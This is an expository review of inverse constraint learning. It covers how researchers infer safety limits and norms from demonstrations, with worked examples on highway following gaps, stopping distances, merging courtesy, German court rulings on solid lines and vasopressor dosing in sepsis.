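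The resulting limit requires a gap of about 3 to 4 seconds. At 20 m/s, cars have to stay roughly 60 to 80 m apart, and at 40 m/s roughly 125 to 150 m. These distances are measured between vehicle centres, so the space between bumpers is a few metres less. Two other methods gave similar gaps at 20 m/s and slightly longer ones, 160 to 180 m, at 40 m/s.

Nobody knows the true limit, so the researchers counted how many of the real drivers' combinations of speed and distance each method forbade. Their own method forbade fewer than the other two did. This is a sensible check, but it can only catch a limit that is too strict, because a limit that forbade nothing would also pass.

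They also checked whether the result made sense. The required gap grew with speed, as one would expect. The two other methods also heavily penalized some very large gaps, which is hard to explain as a safety rule.

A gap of 3 to 4 seconds is much longer than the two seconds usually recommended to drivers. At 30 m/s it is 90 to 120 m, while the benchmark built from the same recordings allowed 20 m. These drivers may have been careful, but there are other possible explanations. A driver who is content to travel at the speed of the traffic gains nothing by closing up, and may prefer a long gap because it means less braking. Some drivers may have counted seconds out of habit from their driving lessons, or left room for others out of courtesy. If the road was quiet, many may have had no car close ahead. The method attributes the effects of all these factors to the constraint unless the assumed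 reward already accounts for them.

The same researchers' study of lane changes shows how this can happen. They selected about 1,000 trips in which a car changed lanes with no other vehicles around, and learned a limit on sideways speed. The limit forbids moving away from the lane the driver is trying to enter. The researchers describe such movements as relatively unsafe, but on an empty road, the obvious reason drivers didn't steer away from their target lane is that they wanted to reach it.

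Other work on traffic has an even weaker check. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, learned how typical each change in a vehicle's position and speed is, then built a planner that allows only sufficiently typical changes. They report that the planner broke this rule 0% of the time, but the planner enforces the rule, so this figure is no evidence that real drivers follow it. They also set the following distance in their experiments to 10 m by hand instead of learning it from drivers.

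### The crash and the point of no return

Suppose an observer has ruled out these other explanations and knows that no driver at 30 m/s ever gets closer than 75 m to a stationary obstacle. At 74 m, the car is undamaged and the obstacle is still some way off, so why would a driver avoid being there?

The reason may be that at 74 m it is already too late to stop. Engineers who work on safe control call the set of situations in which the harm has already happened the failure set. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and every situation from which the harm can no longer be prevented. Here the failure set is the collision, and the tube also includes being 74 m away at 30 m/s.

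Qadri and colleagues show that safe demonstrations cannot tell an observer which of the two an expert has in mind. Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the failure set, $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$ for its backward reachable tube and $P(\pi)$ for how well a way of driving $\pi$ serves the task. Their lemma states that

$$\arg\max_{\pi\ \text{avoids}\ \mathcal{F}} P(\pi)\;=\;\arg\max_{\pi\ \text{avoids}\ \mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F})} P(\pi).$$

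A driver who enters the tube will crash whatever they do next, so a driver who never crashes never enters it. A driver who never enters the tube also never crashes, because the tube includes every crash. The two rules therefore permit exactly the same ways of driving, and the best way under one is also the best under the other. A driver's record would be the same whether they thought only about the collision or only about the 75 m.

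The lemma holds less reliably for real traffic than for robots. Qadri and colleagues define the tube as every situation in which the worst case leads to failure despite the best possible response. On a highway, the worst case includes the car in front braking as hard as it can, so a driver who tailgates at 30 m/s is in the tube but usually doesn't crash. Records of real driving will therefore include some time in the tube, and how much depends on what one thinks other drivers might do. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) address this problem by first learning from highway data what it is reasonable to expect of other drivers, and then working out what is safe.

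Qadri and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that under certain assumptions the learner recovers the tube exactly. The proof uses a version of the first round of Kim and colleagues' game, in which nothing is forbidden yet and the learner's randomness takes it into every situation at least occasionally. A classifier then learns to tell the learner's situations from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each situation $s$ the score

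$$\hat{c}(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them is in that situation. If the learner is somewhere twice as often as the expert, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If the expert is never there, the score is infinite. The expert never enters the tube, so every situation in the tube gets an infinite score.

The learner can recover the tube and nothing else only if the expert visits every situation outside it. This is the most demanding assumption, and Qadri and colleagues accept that it is difficult to guarantee in practice, though they point out that demonstrations of many tasks come closer to meeting it. In the terms used for the courier, it means that only harm keeps the expert away from a situation, never low reward, habit or lack of opportunity. The theorem therefore describes what a learner finds once those other explanations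 have been ruled out, but doesn't help to rule them out.

### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested whether a practical algorithm also finds the tube. They used Kim and colleagues' game, in which a simulated car had to get past a round obstacle of radius 1. The car moved forward at 0.6 units of distance per unit of time unless its driver intervened, and a disturbance could push it along each axis at a speed of up to 0.6.

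The agile version of the car could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For the sluggish version, both limits were 0.7. Near the obstacle, the agile car could back away at 0.9, faster than a disturbance along its path could push it forward. The sluggish car could reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance could push it into the obstacle.

The researchers used programs that knew where the obstacle was to generate about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. They also calculated each car's true tube on a grid of 8 million combinations of position and heading. The sluggish car's tube was much larger. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the tube, and the researchers attribute the errors to places the demonstrations didn't cover.

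For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle, because a robot that can stop or turn almost instantly can still avoid a collision until just before it happens. Experiments on constraint learning often use agile robots, which may explain why earlier researchers believed that their methods recovered the obstacle itself.

### One obstacle, two stopping distances

Highway vehicles are not agile in this sense. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle that travels at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

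$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 900/12, or 75 m. A truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 900/8, or 112.5 m. Both drivers want to avoid the same collision with the same obstacle, but the car driver avoids being closer than 75 m at that speed and the truck driver avoids being closer than 112.5 m.

A braking limit learned from one vehicle would be wrong for the other. If the truck driver waited until 75 m from the obstacle to brake, the truck would hit it at about 17 m/s (62 km/h). If the car driver used the truck's limit, the car would stop safely but would always start braking 37.5 m earlier than necessary.

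The truck can avoid the first mistake if its controller accounts for the truck's own braking ability when planning ahead. The controller could treat the car's limit, which is 75 m at 30 m/s and shrinks as the truck slows down, as a region the truck must never enter. To stay out of that region, the truck has to start braking at 112.5 m, which is the correct distance. Qadri and colleagues show that, in general, a less agile vehicle that uses a limit this way stays safe but may avoid more than it needs to.

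An observer who misjudges how well a truck brakes will also misjudge what harm its driver is avoiding. Someone who sees the truck start braking 112.5 m from an obstacle, and thinks it brakes like a car, will conclude that the driver is trying to stop 37.5 m short of the obstacle. They might then look for a danger in that gap, although the road there is empty. Zhang and colleagues, whose method must learn a model of the vehicle's motion from the demonstrations, analyse how errors in such a model affect the recovered constraint.

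Skill changes the limit, as equipment does. At 30 m/s, every second of reaction time adds 30 m. A car driver who reacts in one second needs 105 m to stop, and one who takes two seconds needs 135 m. A limit learned from the first driver would be dangerous for the second. This is a problem for any attempt to teach beginners from recordings of experts, because experts can safely enter situations from which a beginner could not recover. The limit also depends on conditions. On a wet road where the same car brakes at only 3 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 150 m. If the record doesn't include the weather, the learned limit will be a mixture of the wet and dry distances.

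The distance a car needs to stop before a stationary obstacle grows with the square of its speed. For a car that brakes at 6 m/s², it rises from 33 m at 20 m/s to 133 m at 40 m/s. If the vehicle in front is moving at the same speed and brakes equally hard, both need the same distance to stop, so the gap only has to cover the reaction time and grows in proportion to speed. The gap that real drivers kept in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* roughly doubled when the speed doubled, so it looks more like a precaution against the vehicle ahead than against a stationary queue. However, a driver who counts seconds out of habit would also keep a gap proportional to speed.

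### From the limit back to the harm

To estimate the failure set from the tubes, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles that move differently, learning a constraint for each, and keeping only the region that all the constraints forbid. For the car and the truck, that region extends 75 m from the obstacle at 30 m/s. Adding a sports car that brakes at 9 m/s² would reduce it to 50 m. Vehicles that brake harder would shrink it further, but none can stop instantly, so a few metres would always remain forbidden at that speed.

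Slow driving is more informative. At 3 m/s, the ordinary car needs only 0.75 m to stop, so its tube almost coincides with the obstacle. A few drivers manoeuvring in a car park would show where the obstacle is much more precisely than thousands on a highway. For other kinds of expert work, the equivalent would be to look at cases where the expert had the most control and could have stopped at any moment. Anything the expert still avoided in those cases is probably close to the harm itself.

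Qadri and colleagues also suggest describing the situation in terms that don't depend on the vehicle. In the braking example, one could record the share of its braking power that a vehicle would need to stop in time. The car at 75 m and the truck at 112.5 m both need exactly 100%. The two drivers' avoidances looked different in metres, but by this measure both drivers avoid needing more braking power than their vehicle has. But to calculate that share, the observer has to know how well each vehicle brakes. With human experts, the corresponding quantity is often their skill, which is harder to measure.

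### Drivers who leave a margin

So far, both drivers have braked at the last possible moment, which hardly anyone does. Suppose a car driver likes 50% more room than necessary and starts braking at 112.5 m. An observer who doesn't know the type of vehicle can't distinguish this cautious car driver from a truck driver who leaves no margin.

Even if we know the vehicle, we can't be sure why the driver leaves the extra 37.5 m. The driver may be allowing for a slow reaction or a patch of oil, in which case the margin prevents harm, or may dislike hard braking. If passengers find anything above 2.5 m/s² unpleasant, a comfortable stop from 30 m/s takes 180 m, and more than half of that distance has nothing to do with safety.

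Comparing drivers can help separate preferences from shared limits. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* describes traffic as a mixture of styles, from aggressive to cautious, under shared limits. If each group keeps a different distance but none goes below 75 m, then 75 m is probably the shared limit and any extra distance is probably a preference. However, this estimate of the limit depends entirely on the most aggressive drivers, who may have been lucky to avoid a crash.

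The same problem affects engineers who want to use learned limits. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) compares the expert with a reference controller, a program that does the task without regard to safety. If the expert departs from the reference controller where following it would have been safe, the method counts the places the expert didn't go as dangerous, and the learned limit is stricter than the true one.

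### Controllers that use the learned limit

Learning the tube instead of the failure set is an advantage for a robot that moves exactly as the expert did, because a safety controller needs the tube to intervene before a crash becomes unavoidable.

The 2025 study turns the learned limit into a safety filter, which leaves the reference controller alone until its actions become dangerous and then changes them as little as possible. The filter relies on a control barrier function $B$, which is positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones. It permits an action only if

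$$\dot{B}+\alpha B\ge 0,$$

where $\dot{B}$ is how fast $B$ is changing and $\alpha$ is a positive number. In other words, the less safety remains, the more slowly the vehicle may use it up.

For the car, $B$ could be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, $B$ is 20 m and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. $B$ may then shrink by at most 10 m per second. Without braking it would shrink by 30 m per second, so the filter has to brake, and the gentlest braking that satisfies the condition is 4 m/s². If $B$ were 60 m, the filter would do nothing.

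The researchers learned a constraint from the demonstrations and used it to label simulated situations as safe or unsafe. They then trained a neural network on these labels to act as $B$, rather than writing $B$ by hand. For comparison, they trained another network on the true labels.

| Simulated task | Collisions, learned labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, true labels |
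|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot passing a round obstacle | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car at a fixed speed passing a square obstacle | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadcopter staying off the ground | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

For the pendulum, "collision" means leaving the permitted range. In the first three tasks, the learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones, and the filters were better overall than those from two earlier methods. The quadcopter, which has the most complicated movement, did much worse. A slower version of the training reduced its collision rate to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with the true labels.

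The study gives tailgating as an example of a failure that is hard to define, but none of its four tasks involves traffic, and programs supplied all the demonstrations. The method also needs a cost cut-off above which a situation counts as unsafe. The researchers used values between 0.3 and 0.6 for different tasks and found that a poor choice could seriously harm performance. They recommend trying several values and keeping the best, but that requires knowing what counts as a failure, as with Scobee and Sastry's threshold.

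Safety filters can also help with the inverse problem. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) let robots infer one another's constraints by observing how each robot's filter changes its actions. They prove that the inference converges under certain conditions and test it on four-legged robots. The method works because the observer can exploit the filter's structure. A human driver's filter consists of reaction time, brakes and a preferred margin. An observer would have to measure these separately, perhaps in a driving simulator, before using the driver's braking to infer the harm being avoided.

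## Merging and yielding: whether courtesy is a limit or a preference

A driver who wants to change lanes will often let a usable gap go by, because taking it would make the car behind brake. Nobody would be hurt, but the other driver might lose time, get a fright or feel that someone had pushed in. Most drivers could probably describe this harm if asked, so it is hardly tacit. They would find it harder to say how small a gap is too small, or how long they would wait for a better one.

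Drivers may also differ in how strictly they avoid making others brake. Some may refuse to do so however late they are, which would make courtesy a limit. Others may dislike doing so but do it when in a hurry, which would make courtesy a preference.

### What drivers usually do

Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, wanted automated cars to fit in with the local driving culture, so they measured how people drive in Michigan. Their speed data covered 2,468 drivers and 3.7 million kilometres. Their data on following distance came from 161,009 stretches of driving in 98 cars with cameras that measured the distance to the vehicle ahead. Cameras also recorded another vehicle moving into the space in front 422,249 times.

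| Behaviour | Highways | Local roads |
|---|---|---|
| Average time gap to the vehicle in front, for the middle half of drivers | 1.2–1.6 s | 1.8–2.3 s |
| Distance to the car behind when a vehicle starts to move in (90% leave more) | 17 m | 22 m |
| Time to a collision at that moment, if the car behind is catching up (90% leave more) | 12 s | 7 s |
| Duration of the lane change, for the middle 40% | 3.6–8.1 s | 1.8–4.0 s |

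Distance alone is a poor measure of how much moving in inconveniences the driver behind. At 30 m/s, a vehicle covers 17 m in little more than half a second. Leaving so small a gap sounds rude, but on average the vehicle that moved in was slightly faster than the one behind it, so the gap was already growing.

Beale and Ali (2025), in *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development*, did something similar on a larger scale. They summarized speed, speeding, headway, following distance and lane position for more than 3,400 American drivers, who covered 34 million miles between 2010 and 2013. Anyone can use their online tool to compare groups. On roads with a 65 mph limit, for example, drivers aged 16 to 19 were less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead for about 48% of the miles they spent following one, compared with about 30% for drivers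 aged 65 to 69.

### Why a typical value is not yet a norm

Beale and Ali call all of this "normative" driving, meaning ordinary driving. But a norm usually means something people expect of one another and object to when somebody ignores it. On the same 65 mph roads, the teenagers drove about three-quarters of their miles at up to 15 mph over the limit. That is typical of them, but it doesn't show that they would think badly of a friend who kept to 65.

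Typical behaviour also varies too much from place to place to settle what people owe each other. Li, Klavins and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Built Environment Factors Influencing Driver Yielding Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, filmed more than 3,300 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at 18 intersections in Minnesota. Drivers yielded 70% of the time at the intersection with the most encounters and never at two others. One of these two had only 20 encounters, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%, but the difference is still far too large to be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that drivers at quiet intersections don't expect to meet a pedestrian. If so, drivers at all three intersections may accept the same norm and differ only in how often they think of it.

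Huang and colleagues propose that an automated car should be no more aggressive than 90% of human lane changes, which gives the 17 m and 22 m limits in the table. This is a reasonable engineering rule, but they chose the 90% themselves, and nothing in the data shows that drivers tolerate a gap of 18 m and resent one of 16 m.

To find out when a gap becomes rude, researchers would have to look at how other people react. Some of the vehicles in the Michigan project recorded braking, so researchers may be able to find out how small a gap makes a driver brake when someone moves in. If braking became much more common below a certain gap, that gap would be a better candidate for the limit of courtesy than any percentile. The braking would still not show whether the driver thought the other had done anything wrong.

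### Charging a driver for other people's inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, start from the inconvenience itself. They were worried about automated cars that predict how people will respond and take advantage of it, for example by cutting in because the person behind will brake. Their remedy is to charge the car for the trouble it causes. The car minimizes

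$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{other}}^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

Here $C_{\text{self}}$ covers the car's own safety, speed and comfort, $C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost to the other driver, and $C_{\text{other}}^{\text{alt}}$ is what that driver's cost would have been otherwise. The weight $\lambda_c$ sets how much courtesy counts. Suppose the driver behind would have had a cost of 2 if left alone, but has a cost of 5 after the merge. The courtesy term is then 3. If the merge had lowered the cost to 1, the term would be zero rather than −1, so the car gets no credit for helping the other driver. Sun and colleagues justify this with the psychological finding that people mind losses more than they enjoy gains.

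It is hard to decide what "otherwise" means. Sun and colleagues try three versions, in which the automated car was not there, did everything it could to help, or kept doing what it was doing. All three give the same result for a lane change. But suppose a person wants to turn right onto a road where the automated car is approaching from the left. If the comparison is with the car keeping its speed, the person would have had to slow down anyway, so the car goes first and causes no inconvenience. Under the other two versions, the car gives way. Whether going first is inconsiderate depends on what the other driver was entitled to expect, which can't be determined by measuring braking.

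In simulations, the car left larger gaps as the weight on courtesy rose. When the other driver was going a little faster, the courteous car merged behind instead of in front. A car with a very high courtesy weight had to pass an obstacle on a two-way road, and it backed up to hold off a third vehicle until the human driver had gone by.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether real drivers behave as if they were subject to such a penalty. They took 153 left lane changes from recordings of Interstate 80 in California and used 100 of them to learn two cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning. The selfish one had terms for speed, smoothness, progress towards the new lane and distance from surrounding cars. The other added a courtesy term. An extra term nearly always improves the fit to the training data, so the fair comparison is on the remaining 53 lane changes. There, the model with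 courtesy produced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the car behind. Sun and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but they show the prediction errors only in a chart and don't state the averages.

The result suggests that drivers respond to something about the car behind that the selfish model leaves out, but that something may not be courtesy. The model's safety term depends only on distance, so it is the same for a car closing fast as for one keeping pace at that distance. A driver afraid of being hit from behind would also leave more room for the faster car. Slow queues might distinguish courtesy from fear, because pushing into one annoys other drivers but is unlikely to injure the driver who does it.

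Adding courtesy cut the learned weight on speed to about a hundredth of its previous value and made the weight on smooth acceleration more than a hundred times larger, both relative to the weight on reaching the new lane. An observer who tried to infer constraints by taking the selfish model as the known reward would therefore have started from a very different idea of what drivers want.

Sun and colleagues also didn't compare their courtesy term with a fixed limit on inconvenience, so their test can't show whether drivers treat courtesy as a preference or a limit.

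### How a limit turns into a price

Even a direct comparison might have failed, because a limit and a price can produce identical behaviour, as they did on the courier's usual trips. As before, let $J(\pi,f)$ be the expected total of $f$ when a driver follows policy $\pi$. Let $r$ be the driver's own reward, $c$ the inconvenience to others and $\delta$ the most inconvenience the driver will cause. Maximizing $J(\pi,r)$ while keeping $J(\pi,c)$ at or below $\delta$ is usually equivalent to solving

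$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi,r)-\lambda\,\big[J(\pi,c)-\delta\big].$$

The number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets the penalty per unit of inconvenience. If the driver exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and $\lambda$ rises until exceeding the limit no longer benefits the driver. If the driver would stay under the limit anyway, $\lambda$ falls to zero. Once $\lambda$ settles at a value $\lambda^*$, the term $\lambda^*\delta$ is the same whatever the driver does, so it can't affect the choice. The driver therefore maximizes $r-\lambda^* c$, exactly as someone with a soft penalty of $\lambda^*$ would.

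For example, suppose a merging driver can choose how many seconds of delay, $x$, to cause the car behind. Taking a smaller gap saves the driver time, but each extra second of delay saves less than the last. Suppose the benefit to the driver is $6x-x^2$ points. A driver who cared about nobody else would choose 3 seconds. A driver who refuses to cause more than 1 second of delay would choose 1 second. A driver who has no limit, but minds each second of delay as much as losing 4 points, would maximize $6x-x^2-4x$ and also choose 1 second. The last two drivers would behave the same way in any number of ordinary merges.

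Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this equivalence to simplify the algorithms. In the game that Kim and colleagues set up between a policy player and a constraint player, somebody also has to choose the multiplier. Written out in full, the algorithm solves

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c),$$

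where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. Hugessen and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ can be left out if the set of candidate costs includes every positive multiple of each candidate. If "one point per second of delay" is a candidate, then "four points per second" has to be one too. Searching for a cost of one point and a price of 4 is then the same as searching for a cost of four points. The problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in which part of the reward is known and the algorithm looks for a correction to subtract from it.

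The condition fails for methods that keep every score between 0 and 1, such as Anwar and colleagues', because multiplying a score of 0.5 by 4 takes it outside that range. Hugessen and colleagues therefore let the cost grow freely, except in situations the expert visited, where they push it towards zero.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler method on five simulated robot tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. With some further adjustments, it generally earned more reward before its first violation and had violations in fewer episodes than MECL, one of the methods in the highway comparison. Results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods used different training algorithms, so they don't conclude that theirs is always better.

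For tacit harms, the theorem matters more than the scores because it shows that a method meant to find constraints can return the same function as one meant to find preferences. If a researcher runs a constraint-finding method on recorded merges and gets a "constraint", that label comes from the choice of method and is not evidence that drivers treat courtesy as a limit.

The difference appears when the learned function is used in a new setting. Hugessen and colleagues note that it can still serve as a constraint in another task, but needs a new multiplier. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches directly. Learning a correction to the reward takes less data than learning a separate constraint, but the correction transfers less well and may not keep behaviour safe in a new environment.

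### A driver in a hurry

Changing the rewards separated the two explanations for the courier. For a merging driver, the obvious thing to change is how rushed the driver is. In the table, which continues the example, being late doubles the value of the driver's time, and having a free afternoon halves it.

| Value of the driver's time | Delay caused by a driver with a limit of 1 s | Delay caused by a driver with a price of 4 points per second | Price that would imitate the limit |
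|---|---|---|---|
| Half the usual | 1 s | None | 2 |
| Usual | 1 s | 1 s | 4 |
| Double | 1 s | 2 s | 8 |

If a driver becomes less courteous when late, courtesy is a preference traded off against time, at least over that range of urgency. Lowering the stakes also tests this and is easier to arrange. A driver with a preference becomes more considerate when there is no hurry, whereas one with a limit keeps driving as aggressively as the limit allows.

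Lindner and colleagues ran a version of this test in a driving simulator. The experts were programs that turned left or right at an intersection while obeying shared rules, such as those on speed and distance to other vehicles. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to learn penalties from these trips, then rewarded a new driver for going straight. The new driver usually avoided crashes, which reduced its reward anyway, but ignored rules that got in the way of its reward. It broke the rules much more often than when the task stayed the same, probably because the penalties were no longer the right size for the new task. The researchers' own method treated the rules as limits and stayed safe, though sometimes by standing still in front of the intersection.

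*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* applied Hugessen and colleagues' method to small robot cars in a model town. The researchers rewarded speed and used a program that drove well to learn a penalty for leaving the right-hand lane. In simulation, the resulting car stayed in its lane more than one rewarded only for speed, and nearly twice as much on the larger track. But it left the lane more often than two other versions, which kept to the lane but hardly moved forward. The expert program both kept to the lane and moved forward easily. So a penalty learned from an expert who keeps to a rule can still produce a driver who breaks it to go faster.

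These experiments show what goes wrong when someone treats a real limit as a preference that can be traded against other goals, but they don't show which of the two people have. Li and colleagues cite some indirect evidence from a study of a two-lane roundabout, where up to 75% of drivers yielded to pedestrians at 15 mph but only about half did at 20 mph. We would expect this if drivers weigh yielding against the inconvenience of stopping, which is greater at higher speeds. However, faster drivers also have less time to notice a pedestrian, and they may be less considerate to begin with.

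A better test would compare the same driver when late and when not. Suppose a driver makes someone else brake on 5% of merges when not in a hurry, and that being late would raise this to 15% if courtesy is a preference but leave it unchanged if courtesy is a limit. An observer could record 100 hurried merges and conclude that courtesy is a preference if ten or more make another driver brake. The observer would be wrong about 3% of the time if the rate is still 5%, and about 6% of the time if it has risen to 15%. A few months of commuting could supply that many merges. Traffic would have to be similar on both kinds of trip, because people are often late at rush hour, when gaps are small and even a considerate driver makes others brake.

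The existing databases don't quite allow this comparison. In Huang and colleagues' 422,249 cases, the driver who moved in was a stranger, and nobody knows whether that person was late. The recordings behind Beale and Ali's summaries identify drivers and trips, so researchers could compare a person's weekday mornings with their Sundays, but the summaries don't cover merging. A driving simulator with a bonus for arriving on time would give researchers more control, but real people would have to drive the other cars because participants have no reason to be polite to a program.

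The result could also be ambiguous. If a late driver is as considerate as ever, the preference for courtesy may outweigh the hurry, or the driver may be merging out of habit. Many drivers probably have both a preference and a limit. They will make someone brake gently to save time, but they won't move into a space where the other car would have to swerve. In the example, a driver whose preference has a weight of 4 and whose limit is 2 seconds would cause 1 second of delay on an ordinary day, 2 seconds when late, and still 2 seconds when very late. A researcher who compared only the first two would miss the limit, so the test needs several levels of hurry.

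### Norms that courts put into words

Some unwritten rules of the road get written down, usually when two drivers collide and a court has to decide who was at fault. Borges, Wüst and colleagues (2022), in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, collected such rules for one road marking, the solid line that German drivers must not cross. They found 173 court decisions about the line, of which 35 stated a rule. Three to five legal experts examined each relevant passage, put the rule into "if..., then" form and discussed any disagreement. They counted a rule as recognized only if a court of the highest rank or at least two other courts had stated it, and no court had contradicted it. They also searched eleven legal commentaries.

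The traffic regulation contains one or two rules about the line, depending on how one counts. Drivers must not cross it or drive on it, and where it divides the road they must keep to the right of it. In their conclusion, Borges and colleagues count 21 further norms from court decisions and legal literature. Their totals are inconsistent, as elsewhere they count 21 or 16 from the courts alone, but on any count most of the rules about the line are not in the regulation.

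Germany's Federal Supreme Court stated in 1987 that a driver on a road too narrow for overtaking without crossing the center line may rely on not being overtaken. In that case, a woman had turned off the road just as a bus was overtaking her. So the line also protects the driver in front, who may have stopped checking for overtaking vehicles. Someone who watched thousands of drivers stay on their side of the line would probably think they were only avoiding oncoming traffic.

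Another norm is an exception to the rule against crossing the line. A court in Hamm held in 1960 that drivers may cross it to pass a parked vehicle if this endangers nobody. The court insisted that drivers can't decide for themselves when to obey the line, and the exception doesn't apply if the obstacle will soon be gone.

This is a limit with an exception, rather than an absolute limit or a preference that other goals can outweigh. Under the court's rule, a parked van can justify crossing the line even for a driver in no hurry, but being late for work cannot. In a record of behaviour, though, the rule would look much like a preference, because drivers cross the line when staying behind it would delay them most. Scobee and Sastry's original method would reject the line as a constraint after the first crossing to pass a parked van. To recognize a limit with an exception, an observer would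 have to vary the hurry and the obstacle separately. If drivers cross for the van whether or not they are late, and never cross because they are late, a limit with an exception explains the record better than a preference does.

Court decisions, unlike behavioural records, give reasons, including the harm that a rule prevents. But they cover only disputes that reach a court, and judges on Germany's lower courts decide case by case whether to publish their rulings. A driver who has to brake because someone pushed in doesn't normally sue. So this method is likely to find rules about crashes and miss most of what people mean by courtesy. Courts also state what drivers ought to do, which may not be what good drivers do.

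Borges and colleagues collected these norms because German law requires automated cars to obey traffic rules by themselves. A car programmed with only the written rule about the line could wait behind a parked van until the van's owner came back. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for courtesy. In heavy traffic, the law requires a driver who changes lanes not to hit anyone, but it doesn't specify how drivers should make room for each other. A car that stops for exactly three seconds at every stop sign may leave the people around it wondering why it isn't moving. Wang and colleagues stress that they want automated cars to understand what other drivers expect, not to break the law.

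Huang and colleagues suspect that such misunderstandings cause collisions. They point out that other vehicles ran into Waymo's automated test cars in California 13 times in 2015 and 2016, but only 3 times in 2017. However, the cars drove only 352,000 miles in 2017, compared with 636,000 in 2016 alone, and there were too few collisions to show a trend. The counts also don't show what the cars were doing when other drivers hit them. If unusual driving was the cause, the collisions should cluster where the cars departed most from local practice, for example where they braked at a gap that nearly every human driver would have taken.

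## Drug doses in intensive care

Recordings of traffic contain very few crashes, so an observer can seldom check whether something drivers avoid would have hurt anyone. Intensive care records, by contrast, include many deaths. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, used the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. With data like these, it should be possible to check what happens to patients when a doctor does something that doctors usually avoid.

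In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes two main ways of raising it. Doctors can run fluid into a vein, or they can give vasopressors, which are drugs such as norepinephrine. Too much fluid can injure the organs, and too much of a vasopressor can narrow the blood vessels until the fingers or the gut get too little blood.

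Any intensive care doctor could name these harms, so they are not tacit. Doctors would find it harder to say what dose is too high for a particular patient at a particular moment, and researchers hope to find that limit in the records.

Studies of sepsis dosing usually divide each patient's stay into four-hour steps. For each step, they average measurements such as blood pressure and record how much fluid and vasopressor the patient received. Four hours is a long time in sepsis, and if a doctor doubles a dose for twenty minutes and then lowers it again, the record barely shows it.

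### Asking for an impossible recovery

Computer programs that learn to treat sepsis sometimes recommend excessive doses or abrupt dose changes. An exact rule against such recommendations is difficult to write, so Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) built a method that infers a limit from what doctors did. They describe this method, the Constraint Transformer, in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*.

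They first counted how often the vasopressor dose went above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min), which is 60 micrograms a minute for a patient who weighs 80 kg. Doctors exceeded this in 2.27% of cases, and an earlier learned policy did so in 7.44%. Doctors suddenly changed the dose by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min in 2.45% of cases, and the earlier policy did so in 21.00%.

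These percentages probably don't all have the same denominator. A change of more than 0.75 needs a dose above 0.75 either before or after it, and each high dose can be part of at most two changes. High doses in 7.44% of steps could therefore produce sudden changes in at most about 15% of steps. Still, the earlier policy was clearly much more erratic than the doctors.

The same dose can be reasonable for one patient and too risky for another who has not yet had enough fluid, so the Constraint Transformer evaluates each decision using the patient's history. A transformer is a neural network that weighs the earlier parts of a sequence when it interprets the latest part. This one uses the patient's past measurements and treatments to assign a penalty to the present step. A further layer gives more weight to the steps that seem critical.

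The way researchers summarize a patient's history can greatly change which treatments a learned policy recommends. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tried a crude summary that ignored the past and sorted patients into 100 groups by their current measurements. They learned a treatment policy from these groups, then repeated the sorting four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices, although the patients and the learning method were the same.

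To learn a cost, the Constraint Transformer also needs examples of treatment that breaks the limit. Nobody can try out bad treatment on patients, so Fang and colleagues generate the examples. They train a second model on the records to continue a patient's history in a way that fits a given total reward, then set that reward unrealistically high. The model produces treatments that doctors did not use, and the method treats these as violations. It adjusts the cost until it is low for doctors' decisions and high for the generated ones, and finally trains a new treatment policy to achieve high reward while keeping the cost down.

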